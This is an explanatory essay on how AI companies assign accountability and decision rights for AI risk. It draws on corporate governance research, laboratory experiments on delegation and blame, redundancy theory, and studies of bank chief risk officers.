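# Where accountability for AI risk should sit inside AI companies

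## What a dedicated risk officer is and how such posts end

A dedicated risk officer is a senior person whose main job is to oversee one kind of risk across a whole organisation. Banks have chief risk officers, many large firms have chiefs for information security or sustainability, and AI developers have created similar posts, such as Responsible Scaling Officer and head of preparedness. The officer normally does not build or sell the product. Line executives do that, and they run the activity that creates the risk, which at an AI company means research and product. AI companies have also renamed, merged and closed risk officer posts, which leaves it unclear who takes over the officer's decisions.

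Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model next week. In one of the last tests, the model gives more help with breaking into computer networks than the company's safety framework (its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks) seems to allow. The result is ambiguous, and a proper rerun would take ten days. Someone has to be able to delay the launch, and someone has to be accountable if the model is released and does damage. These need not be the same person, and it may not be obvious who either of them is. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which applies a common scheme of corporate risk management to AI developers, starts from this uncertainty about whether the job falls to the researchers and engineers or to someone else.

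### Answering, deciding, advising, checking

Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. In the example, it falls on whoever must explain the launch to the board, a regulator or a court, and can lose pay or position over it. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, delay or stop something. The head of product, the chief executive or a committee may hold it, provided the launch actually waits when the holder says no. Advice does not carry that power. A safety researcher who writes a memo recommending the rerun has given advice, even if everyone reads the memo carefully. Assurance comes from someone not involved in the work, who checks whether the company ran the tests its policy requires and whether the board received accurate results.

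Companies can assign accountability and decision rights badly. A risk officer who is accountable for launches but has no right to decide on them takes the blame for launches they could not have stopped. If the officer can decide but isn't accountable, they can approve or block a launch without personal consequences. And when six people advise on a launch, it may turn out that nobody made the decision.

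### The three lines

The usual scheme for keeping these jobs apart is called the three lines. Operating teams own the risk, a separate function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from the risk-software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noticed in 2003 that many firms already worked this way. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and last revised it in July 2026. In the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the board is now the primary audience.

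*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the three lines at an AI provider to the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department, and internal audit, in that order. In the example, the research and product teams are the first line, since they designed the tests and own the result. The risk officer is in the second line and asks what problems the ambiguous result might be hiding and why the rerun can't happen before launch. Internal audit reviews how both lines behaved. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that auditors take on no management responsibility and make no decisions, and that they report to the board so that managers cannot pressure them.

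The scheme gives the risk officer less authority than the title might suggest. Protecht quotes the 2026 text as holding that management "owns and manages risks". In Protecht's summary, the first line decides, the second improves the quality of decisions, and the third gives assurance about how people made them. A risk officer who can veto a launch therefore has more authority than the ordinary second-line role provides, and a company could adopt the three lines in full and still have nobody below the chief executive, apart from the head of product, with the power to hold the launch for ten days.

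### How executive posts spread and settle

The number of specialist executives has grown for decades. *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012) counted the people who reported directly to the chief executive at large US firms, using a confidential pay survey of about 300 companies for 1986 to 1999 and organisation charts from 43 companies for the mid-2000s. The average rose from about five to ten. Functional managers, who run one specialism such as finance or law across the whole company, rose from 3.1 to 6.7. General managers, who run a business unit and usually answer for its profit, rose from 1.6 to 2.9. The data do not show how many of the added posts were new and how many had existed at a lower level, or whether the change in reporting lines also changed who made any decisions.

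Evidence on executive pay gives a reason not to assume that a new risk officer takes any decisions away from the head of product. Guadalupe, Wulf and Li, in *The Rise of the Functional Manager*, report that division managers' total pay was 5.4% lower when another executive on the product side, such as a chief marketing officer, joined the top team. They found no such link for heads of administrative functions such as law or human resources. Their explanation is that marketing chiefs coordinate work that earns revenue, while administrative chiefs mostly monitor the divisions and check compliance. If pay tracks responsibility, division managers lost some of theirs to marketing chiefs but none to administrative chiefs. A risk officer looks much more like a general counsel than a marketing chief. The inference about risk officers rests on correlations in other industries.

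Companies create such posts for several reasons. The work may have outgrown the existing executives, or competitors may already have the post. New rules may require specialist knowledge. Deloitte, the consultancy, found that top teams at Fortune 500 companies grew from 6.7 to 8.2 executives between 2018 and 2023, and it lists regulation among the causes. A company may also want to show investors, staff or governments that it takes a subject seriously, which is not always an empty gesture. INSEAD Knowledge's *The X Factor in Crafting New CXO Roles Successfully*, which draws on about 560 reports by consulting and executive search firms, notes that a new title can make a company's commitment more visible and the company more accountable for it. It also warns about new chiefs who arrive without a clear mandate or agreed decision rights.

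*Changing the C-suite* (Svejenova and Alvarez, 2017) argues that companies create new chief officer roles strategically, in response to competing and sometimes conflicting outside demands, rather than simply copying one another. An AI developer faces such demands when its investors want a model released and its regulators want more testing, and appointing a risk officer is one way to respond to both.

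The chief financial officer is the clearest case of a post that lasted. Zorn (2003), in *Le triomphe du directeur financier*, tracked 429 large US companies from 1963 to 2000. None had a chief financial officer before the late 1960s; treasurers and controllers kept the books and had little say in strategy. The first adopters included conglomerates such as Olin and Rockwell, but a decade later only 8% of the companies had the post. Zorn attributes this slow start to symbolic imitation. In the late 1970s, new accounting rules required large companies to report the effects of inflation, and executives worried about how this would affect their reported profits. The business press exaggerated the danger and presented the chief financial officer as the remedy. From the mid-1980s the job shifted towards managing the share price and analysts' expectations. By 2000 more than 80% of the companies had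 a chief financial officer, while only one in three had a chief operating officer, the chief executive's usual deputy in the conglomerate years.

The post of finance chief survived by changing its purpose, and its survival is poor evidence that it made company accounts more honest. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, won an award from *CFO Magazine* in 1999, and television later showed his arrest. Zorn links the accounting scandals of those years to a job that had come to revolve around meeting profit forecasts. The person responsible for accurate accounts now had a stake in what they showed. This is close to a dual role, in which one person holds both a risk post and a post that benefits from taking the risk.

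US lawmakers responded by attaching consequences to named people. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must both certify the accounts, and both must repay bonuses if the company has to restate its earnings (Erhemjamts, Gupta and Tumennasan, 2009, *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley Act on CFO Compensation and Rank*). The chief executive therefore could not pass the whole duty to the finance chief. The paper cites Burks (2007), who found that finance chiefs' departures were associated with restatements that were not obvious fraud by top managers after the Act, but not before it. The post still kept its standing. At the S&P 1,500 companies in the paper's sample, the finance chief was among the five best-paid executives in 54% of cases in 1994, 69% in 2000 and 93% in 2006, a rise that began before the law.

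### Symbolic adoption

Zorn's account of the early years raises the possibility that a post exists and changes nothing. Symbolic adoption means creating a post or policy that satisfies outsiders while decisions go on as before. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations take up structures that look legitimate, with or without proof that they work, and often keep them separate from daily activity. *The CIO Position at the Crossroads* (Denford and Dacin, 2009) applies this to the chief information officer, describing a symbolic case in which the company announces the post but leaves its holder out of the top management team. The equivalent at an AI company would be a risk officer who receives a worrying test result only after the company has committed to a launch date.

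Law can make a symbolic post more attractive. Zorn places Edelman's 1990 study among early work on largely symbolic practices that organisations used to signal a commitment to equality. A law against discrimination may not specify which office or procedure would satisfy it, and a company can point to a new office long before anyone can measure whether its hiring has become fairer. A vaguely worded duty to manage AI risk would let a company do the same by appointing a risk officer.

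It is less clear when in a post's life to expect this. Denford and Dacin take from Meyer and Rowan the prediction that early adopters want the practical benefit and later ones want the legitimacy. Zorn's finance chiefs followed a different order, since companies first copied the post as a symbol and it gained real power later. A hollow post may gain power because colleagues have to deal with whoever holds it. A weak mandate in the first year is therefore limited evidence of what the post will become, and it makes more sense to ask whether the officer later gained any decision rights.

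### Two ways for a post to disappear

Denford and Dacin describe two paths for a new executive post. A post that lasts spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near its peak. A post that is a management fashion rises and falls within a short period. Some posts on the falling path are abolished, while others are absorbed, meaning that their duties move into other executives' jobs.

Folding these posts into another executive's job appears to be common. US public companies must disclose the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and generally up to three other top earners. *How the C-Suite Is Evolving*, by Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues, found very few chiefs of data, information security, sustainability or diversity in those disclosures between 2021 and 2025, and infers that executives with broader jobs often carry these duties. The figures cannot show how many posts closed,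 because the disclosures cover only about five people at each company. *How Many Titles Are Too Many?* (2026), by the search firm Korn Ferry, reports that the number of senior executives with multiple titles more than doubled in a decade, as firms cut layers of management and one person took over several portfolios.

Companies sometimes spread a risk officer's duties across other teams because the post has succeeded. If product teams all routinely run the safety tests, and the head of product routinely holds launches over bad results, a separate officer may add little. In other cases, the company is quietly removing the role because it has run short of money or patience, and spreading the duties around is less awkward than dropping them in public. The announcement could be identical in both cases, and would probably describe safety as part of everyone's work.

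A post's title is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In Denford and Dacin's pilot study of 25 companies, General Electric's chief information officer kept his title and his place on the company website, but in 2007 the company dropped the post from the officers listed in its annual filing while still listing other senior vice-presidents. UPS, by contrast, created the post in 1985 and began listing it among its corporate officers in 2000. After the downturns of 1990 and 2001, companies tended to have the chief information officer report to the finance chief instead of the chief executive, with a brief to control costs. The sample is far too small to estimate how often such changes happen, but the same records exist for many other posts.

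When an AI risk post ends, the first thing to check is who now holds the officer's decision right. If the old officer could hold a launch for ten days, then after absorption the company's written policy should name someone else of comparable rank who can, and that person should sometimes use the power. Where the work has become routine, the testers and their budget also survive the change. When the post has been quietly removed, the power to stop a launch tends to lapse or pass to someone more junior, the team scatters, and the change comes soon after a budget cut or a quarrel over a release. It is a warning sign if the head of product inherits the veto over their own launches, because the company has lost the challenge from outside the product team. This is not proof of bad faith, since under the three lines model that executive owned the risk all along. Outsiders can usually check titles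 and published policies, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a launch was ever delayed.

### Two expectations

There are two plausible but conflicting views of what a dedicated risk officer does. One is that the post concentrates attention and authority. Someone who works on a single risk full time notices an odd test result sooner and has the standing to take it to the chief executive, whereas without the post, rerunning the test would be everybody's second priority. The other is that the post lets line executives disengage. The head of product concludes that someone else now owns safety, stops reading the test reports closely, and treats the officer's silence as clearance. Experiments in which people relax when others share a duty lend this worry some support, and chief risk officers at banks offer a close real-world comparison for both views.

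If the first view is right, companies should catch more problems and delay more launches after they appoint an officer, and do worse if they close the post without a replacement. If the second is right, line executives should raise fewer concerns once the officer arrives. Closing the post might even make them more attentive, provided somebody tells them plainly that the duty is theirs again. Both effects could occur in the same company. An officer with the power to hold a launch may prevent more harm than complacency causes, while an adviser with a grand title could cause complacency and prevent little harm. The hardest case to interpret is a post whose removal changes nothing, because the post may have been symbolic from the start, or everybody else may have learned to do its work.

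## Experiments on delegation and shared checking

The worry that a risk officer lets other executives disengage combines two claims. People may behave worse once someone else makes the decision, and they may check less carefully once someone else is checking too. Economists have tested the first claim in laboratory experiments, while the second rests more on models and accident histories.

### Sharing less through an agent

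Most of the experiments adapt the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly divided money with a recipient, either themselves or through agents they hired. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the principal feels less responsible while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders. In the launch example, a head of product who would hesitate to release a model after an ambiguous test might find it easier to let a risk officer approve it, and an officer who owes the job to that head might find it easy to do so.

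Delegation does not always leave recipients worse off. When Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to delegate, those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did, perhaps because the greediest players preferred to decide for themselves. For a company, it therefore matters who hires the risk officer and who can replace one who often objects.

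### How blame moves

Someone who hands over a decision may escape its consequences. The most detailed evidence comes from *Shifting the Blame*, in which Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich. Each group of four had a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients, with 20 points to split. The choice was between a fair split of 5 points each and an unfair split that gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. In the main version, the decider could pick a split or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse. One recipient, drawn at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher treat these deductions as a measure of blame.

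When deciders chose the unfair split themselves, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from them. When a delegate chose it, recipients took 3.96 points from the delegate and only 1.31 from the decider. Deciders seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, against 17% when they could not. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

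The option to delegate made little difference to how the points were divided. Where recipients could punish, 61% of groups got the fair split with delegation available and 63% without it, although each version had fewer than 40 groups. An AI developer could likewise appoint an officer and launch the same models as before, with the chief executive taking less of the blame when a model does damage.

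In a version with ten rounds, recipients kept sparing deciders who delegated, and the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Deciders could also shift some blame by letting a die choose, though much less than by delegating to a person. Those who used a die and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it directly.

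Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for who is responsible. Let p be the probability that observers assign to the unfair split before anyone moves, and q the probability once the decider has delegated. If the delegate then picks the unfair split, the probability has risen from p to 1. The decider's share of the rise is (q − p)/(1 − p), and the delegate's is (1 − q)/(1 − p). If delegating did not raise the probability, the delegate bears all the responsibility. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, against 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29% for one based on intentions. But it put too little responsibility on deciders. Given what people expected of the players, it assigned them about 2%, while recipients gave them a quarter of the punishment.

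Under the formula, a chief executive who appoints a pliable risk officer can bear most of the blame for a reckless launch. Suppose observers put the chance of such a launch at 30% beforehand, and at 80% once they learn that this officer has the decision. The chief executive's share of the blame is then 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. Outsiders would have to know the officer's habits to assign blame this way, and they usually don't.

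An intermediary can be blamed for an unfair outcome they had no power to prevent. Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave intermediaries a choice between two unfair outcomes. Recipients still punished the intermediaries more, and the dictators less, than when dictators chose an unfair outcome directly. The effect on intermediaries disappeared when all they could do was start a random draw. A risk officer is in much the same position if they can choose between launching on Monday and launching on Thursday but can't hold the launch for ten days.

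Delegating the announcement of a decision, but not the decision itself, can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if they heard the news from the spokesperson. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. A company that decides on a launch without its risk officer and then has the officer defend it in public may expose both the officer and the decision maker to more blame.

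### From students to executives

Bartling and Fischbacher left expertise out of their game to isolate blame as a motive for delegating. The players all knew which split was fair. In the launch example, nobody knows whether the test result points to a real danger, and the best reason to give the decision to a risk officer is that the officer is more likely to find out. The game's delegate also gained as much from the unfair split as the decider did. In that respect, the delegate is more like someone with a dual role, such as a head of product who is also in charge of safety, than like an officer whose pay doesn't depend on launches.

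Careers also change the incentives. Even in the ten-round version, the experimenters reshuffled the anonymous groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. A chief executive who lets one risk officer take the blame may struggle to recruit the next, and a board that has watched this happen twice may stop accepting it. On the other hand, an officer who wants to be promoted has reasons to approve launches, and the students in Zurich had no such reasons. We can't tell from the experiments which of these pressures is stronger. The recipients' way of judging seems most likely to carry over to companies, because the public and the press also judge a company's decisions from outside after the harm is done. But outsiders rarely see exactly who made a decision, as the recipients did.

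The experiment in Szymczak (2026) is somewhat closer to company life. Agents on a flat wage chose how hard to work for a principal and how much to give to, or take from, a third party. Principals set targets with ethical limits. The agents took from the third party on average, and those with more generous traits gave no more than the others. The terms of the contract affected how agents behaved, even though nobody could enforce them. If this laboratory result holds in companies, a written mandate may matter more than finding an unusually conscientious risk officer.

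### Moral licensing

Executives might also relax because appointing a risk officer feels like a good deed. Moral licensing is the theory that a good act makes a later bad one feel permitted, and researchers have used it to explain risk-taking at banks. The original experiments, in Monin and Miller's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (2001), were about prejudice. Participants who were given the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another study, participants who first had the chance to select a woman or an African American for a neutral job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job stereotypically associated with the majority. A further study found the effect even when the audience didn't know about the earlier good behaviour, so people may have been reassuring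 themselves as much as others.

Later research has cast doubt on moral licensing. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.31) and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two statistical methods. One gave an estimate of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's hiring study with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect in the scenario about ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction in the one about gender.

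Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, sampled studies at random from the literature and reran them online, aiming for two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Of the 25 findings they compared, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did in the reruns. Another 20% showed the reverse, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour.

Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, pooled 115 experiments and found a much larger effect among participants who were observed (0.65, on nearly the same scale) than among those who weren't (0.13). People taking online surveys are barely observed, which could partly explain the failed replications. Appointing a risk officer is very public, so licensing can't be ruled out there, but it is a weak argument against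 risk officers. Most of the experiments test whether doing something good makes the same person more likely to do something bad afterwards, whereas in a company the chief executive may appoint the officer and the head of product may push for the launch. Donnelly and colleagues list a 2010 study in which a close friend's selection of a minority candidate was enough to produce licensing. One executive's appointment might therefore license another's launch, but studies of licensing have replicated badly.

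### When extra safeguards fail

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He argues that backup arrangements in general, including a second checker, can fail because one cause disables every safeguard at once, because people shirk, or because people take more risks.

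Sagan illustrates shared causes of failure with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. He assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, a figure invented here for illustration, a plane with one engine crashes 1% of the time. With two engines, the crash rate falls to about 0.8%, because the spare usually saves the plane. With three, it rises to about 1.2%, because any of three engines could now catch fire. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

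People can shirk when they know others are there to do the same job, a problem that spare engines don't have. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* recounts how, in August 2007, an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that the pilots believed were conventional. Nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

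As an example of extra risk-taking, Sagan cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold affected both. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the contractor, at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The backup may have been only part of what persuaded them. Other explanations of the decision include pressure to launch and rules that had gradually made abnormal results acceptable. The case closely resembles that of a head of product who launches on an ambiguous result because the risk officer has also seen it.

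Sagan showed that safeguards can backfire, but not how often. In his shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. If each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn adds that guards with enough colleagues might stand and fight where a few would run, and that no public data show which curve is right.

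Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* supports part of Sagan's argument. Shared causes of failure made security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated those causes. Extra risk-taking did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to the shared causes.

### Two reviewers and one test report

The same arithmetic applies to people who review a model before launch. One reviewer who catches 80% of flaws misses 20%. Two such reviewers, if their mistakes are unrelated, together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do better than one only if each catches more than about 55% of flaws, the rate c at which (1 − c)² = 0.2.

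| Reviewers | Each catches | Flaws that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% |
| Two, independent | 80% | 4% |
| Two, independent | 55% | about 20% |
| Two, independent | 50% | 25% |
| Two, with a report that omits 10% of flaws | 80% | about 11% |

Adding a second reviewer does harm only if both reviewers become much less careful. A risk officer who reliably catches 80% of problems ensures that the company misses no more than 20%, even if the head of product stops reading the reports. The danger is greater when the officer catches less than the head of product did. Suppose the head catches 80% alone, and the company adds an officer who catches 60%. If the head stays alert, together they miss 8%. If the head starts catching only 40%, they miss 24%, more than before the appointment. If the company then closes the post and the head still catches only 40%, it misses 60%. Closing a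 post can therefore be much more dangerous than never having created it, unless the head of product knows that the checking is their job again and has time to do it.

*Redundancy and Reliability* presents a short formal model of team monitoring in which extra members keep a system reliable only if a small drop in effort relieves each person of enough of the burden, because then nobody has much reason to slacken further.

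The most fragile assumption in the table is that reviewers are independent. Suppose both reviewers work from the same test report, which omits 10% of the flaws. A reviewer who catches 80% of all flaws is catching eight-ninths of the visible ones. Together, the two reviewers miss one in 81 of the visible flaws and all of the invisible ones, for a total of about 11%. Adding more reviewers of the same report cannot bring that figure below 10%. If the report omits every flaw that a single reviewer would miss, a second reviewer adds nothing.

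A second report helps only if it is prone to different errors from the first. The computing magazine cs4fn describes how the software safety expert Nancy Leveson had programmers write code separately, and their programs gave the same wrong answers. In the launch example, an officer who rereads the ambiguous result adds less protection than one who can have another team do the ten-day rerun with different tests.

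## Chief risk officers in banks

Banks have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s, and researchers can study the results unusually closely because large American banks publish detailed accounts, name their senior executives and have daily share prices. Lending and trading executives decide which loans and trades to make, so they relate to the chief risk officer roughly as a head of product relates to the risk officer at an AI company.

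The comparison has limits. A bank earns money by taking risks, so a good chief risk officer doesn't try to eliminate them, and a bank that takes more risk after appointing one has not necessarily become reckless. Most available measures of risk, such as swings in the share price, capture danger to the bank's investors but can miss harm to outsiders, which is much of what an AI risk officer is there to prevent.

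### Risk chiefs and the growth of derivatives

The least favorable evidence on chief risk officers comes from *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), a sociological study of why American banks bought so many new and untested derivatives before the 2008 crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or whether a borrower defaults. The study covers the holdings of the 157 largest banks between 1995 and 2010. According to an account from the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds (privately negotiated options, swaps and credit derivatives) but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

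The first of two proposed explanations is that the officers themselves favoured the new products. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost some of it in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives feared insolvency. To show their worth, they began to talk less about limiting losses and more about raising profits. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s and new laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives promoted their risk experts to the top team to show they were complying. The experts brought with them the goal of maximising risk-adjusted returns.

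A risk-adjusted return compares the profit from a position with the loss the bank thinks it could suffer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary trade should earn $10 million and could lose $50 million, while a new derivative should earn $6 million and could lose $20 million. The derivative has the better ratio, 30% against 20%, so an officer who maximises the ratio will recommend it. But the bank has never seen the new product go through a crisis. If it could in fact lose $100 million, its ratio is only 6%, and the officer has steered the bank towards the more dangerous trade. In the press release on Newswise, Pernell adds that chief risk officers came to see the cushions banks kept for protection as a waste of shareholders' money, and used derivatives to raise risk to the most the limits allowed.

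As a second explanation, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that trading desk managers policed their own risks less once their bank had a chief risk officer. They call this organisational licensing, after moral licensing, but the managers might also have relaxed simply because risk now looked like somebody else's job.

Comparing newer and older derivatives helps to test these ideas. If banks with risk chiefs had just been expanding all their trading, their use of older derivatives, such as futures and forwards, should have grown too. The pattern fits the officers' agenda well, since the newer products seemed to offer better returns for the measured risk. It is weaker evidence that other managers relaxed, because a careless desk manager could take too much risk with either kind. Holdings also don't show who in the bank wanted them. To observe licensing directly, a researcher would need something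 like a list of the trades that desk managers turned down before and after the appointment.

The second explanation does not easily account for Canada, where many banks also appointed chief risk officers before 2008 but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had different aims, or whether chief executives and large investors kept them in check. In either case, appointing a chief risk officer did not by itself make a bank careless.

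The causation could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to move heavily into complicated derivatives has good reason to hire a risk chief first. A bank can also use derivatives to offset risks it already has, so larger holdings don't always mean greater danger.

### Measuring how much standing the officer had

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They asked how important the risk chief was inside the bank, as well as whether the bank had one. They collected the information by hand, mostly from company filings, for 72 listed banking groups that held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. From it they built an index of the strength of risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009, using six items:

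- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, who covers the whole organisation
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversees risk has worked in banking or finance
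- whether that committee meets more often than the average for all the banks

A statistical method called principal component analysis combines the six items into one number. It gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together, so Ellul and Yerramilli did not have to decide whether pay matters more than committee meetings. Companies disclose pay only for their top earners, so when the risk chief was not among them, the researchers had to guess, and assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive. This probably overstates the standing of many officers, which should make any link between standing and risk harder to find.

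Counting each bank once per year, 81% of observations had a chief risk officer, but the officer was an executive officer in only 40% and among the bank's five best-paid people in 21%. The share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. By then, banks' scores on the index could differ only because of the officer's rank and pay and the board committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher in one year, its tail risk was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower in the next, depending on the method. For a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a loss of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead. The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself at other times, which removes fixed differences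 between cautious and aggressive banks.

Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher went with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects because they compared different banks in two exceptional years. Banks with a high index also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link was no longer significant once the calculation allowed the largest banks to have disproportionately large holdings.

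Ellul and Yerramilli also acknowledge the main objection, which is that a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous trades and give its risk chief a high rank, without the rank reducing the risk. The banks that lost the most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its trades and its risk department. Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for a fixed attitude, but a bank that suddenly became more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude from further statistical tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

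They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of a lender's top five executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers had lower default rates on the mortgages they issued.

### The Dodd-Frank mandate

Better evidence would come from banks that appointed a chief risk officer only because they had to. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of July 2010, came close to providing it. The Act and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer with relevant experience who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

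Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. Their sample contains 980 annual observations of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main measure of risk is the volatility of a bank's daily share returns.

The first method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups of banks changed. One group had no committee or officer when the law passed and had to add one. The other group was also covered by the law but already complied. Both went through the end of the financial crisis and were subject to the rest of the law. Subtracting one group's change from the other's should remove these shared influences and leave the effect of the new committee or officer.

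| Banks covered by the law | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a risk committee (38 banks) | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| Had to add a committee (14 banks) | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| Already had a chief risk officer (19 banks) | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |
| Had to add an officer (4 banks) | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |

Volatility fell in every group, but slightly less at banks that had to add a committee or an officer. These raw differences are small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for size, profits and other characteristics, Balasubramanyan and colleagues still found no effect from committees. Adding an officer, however, was associated with an increase in volatility of 0.4 percentage points relative to banks that did not have to add one, or 23% of the typical level.

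The 23% rise rests on four banks, and the crisis probably explains it. A difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had the law not changed. But banks that already had a chief risk officer became more volatile during the crisis than the four that didn't, so their volatility fell further afterwards. The calculation counts the smaller fall at the four banks as an increase caused by their new officers. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect disappeared. They also found no significant effect of new officers on derivatives trading or on a commercial estimate of each bank's chance of default.

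The same problem affects the paper's more encouraging result, that bank risk in general fell strongly after Dodd-Frank. In the comparison of committees, the adjusted fall in volatility is about 1.1 percentage points with the crisis years included and only 0.2 without them, so most of the law's apparent effect may just be due to the end of the crisis.

The second method, regression discontinuity, tests for a sudden jump at a legal cut-off. A bank with $9.9 billion of assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger one must have a risk committee. If committees make banks safer, risk should drop abruptly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion of assets in the years after the law. Average volatility was about 1.9% both just below and just above the cut-off, and a fuller analysis found no significant jump. They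 had only about 70 bank-years of data, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The paper could not run this test for officers because only two suitable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion of assets, and only one had between $50 billion and $70 billion. Its summary reports that neither committees nor officers affected risk near the thresholds. This fairly describes the evidence on committees, but nobody has tested the claim for officers.

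The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reaches the same overall conclusion. The researchers summarized the updated results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They extended the data to 2018, used five measures of risk and ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the remaining 83%. The 14% is poor evidence that the mandate did harm, because the 120 versions reuse the same banks and so are not independent tests. There were still too few banks near the $50 billion cut-off to test the effect of risk officers there.

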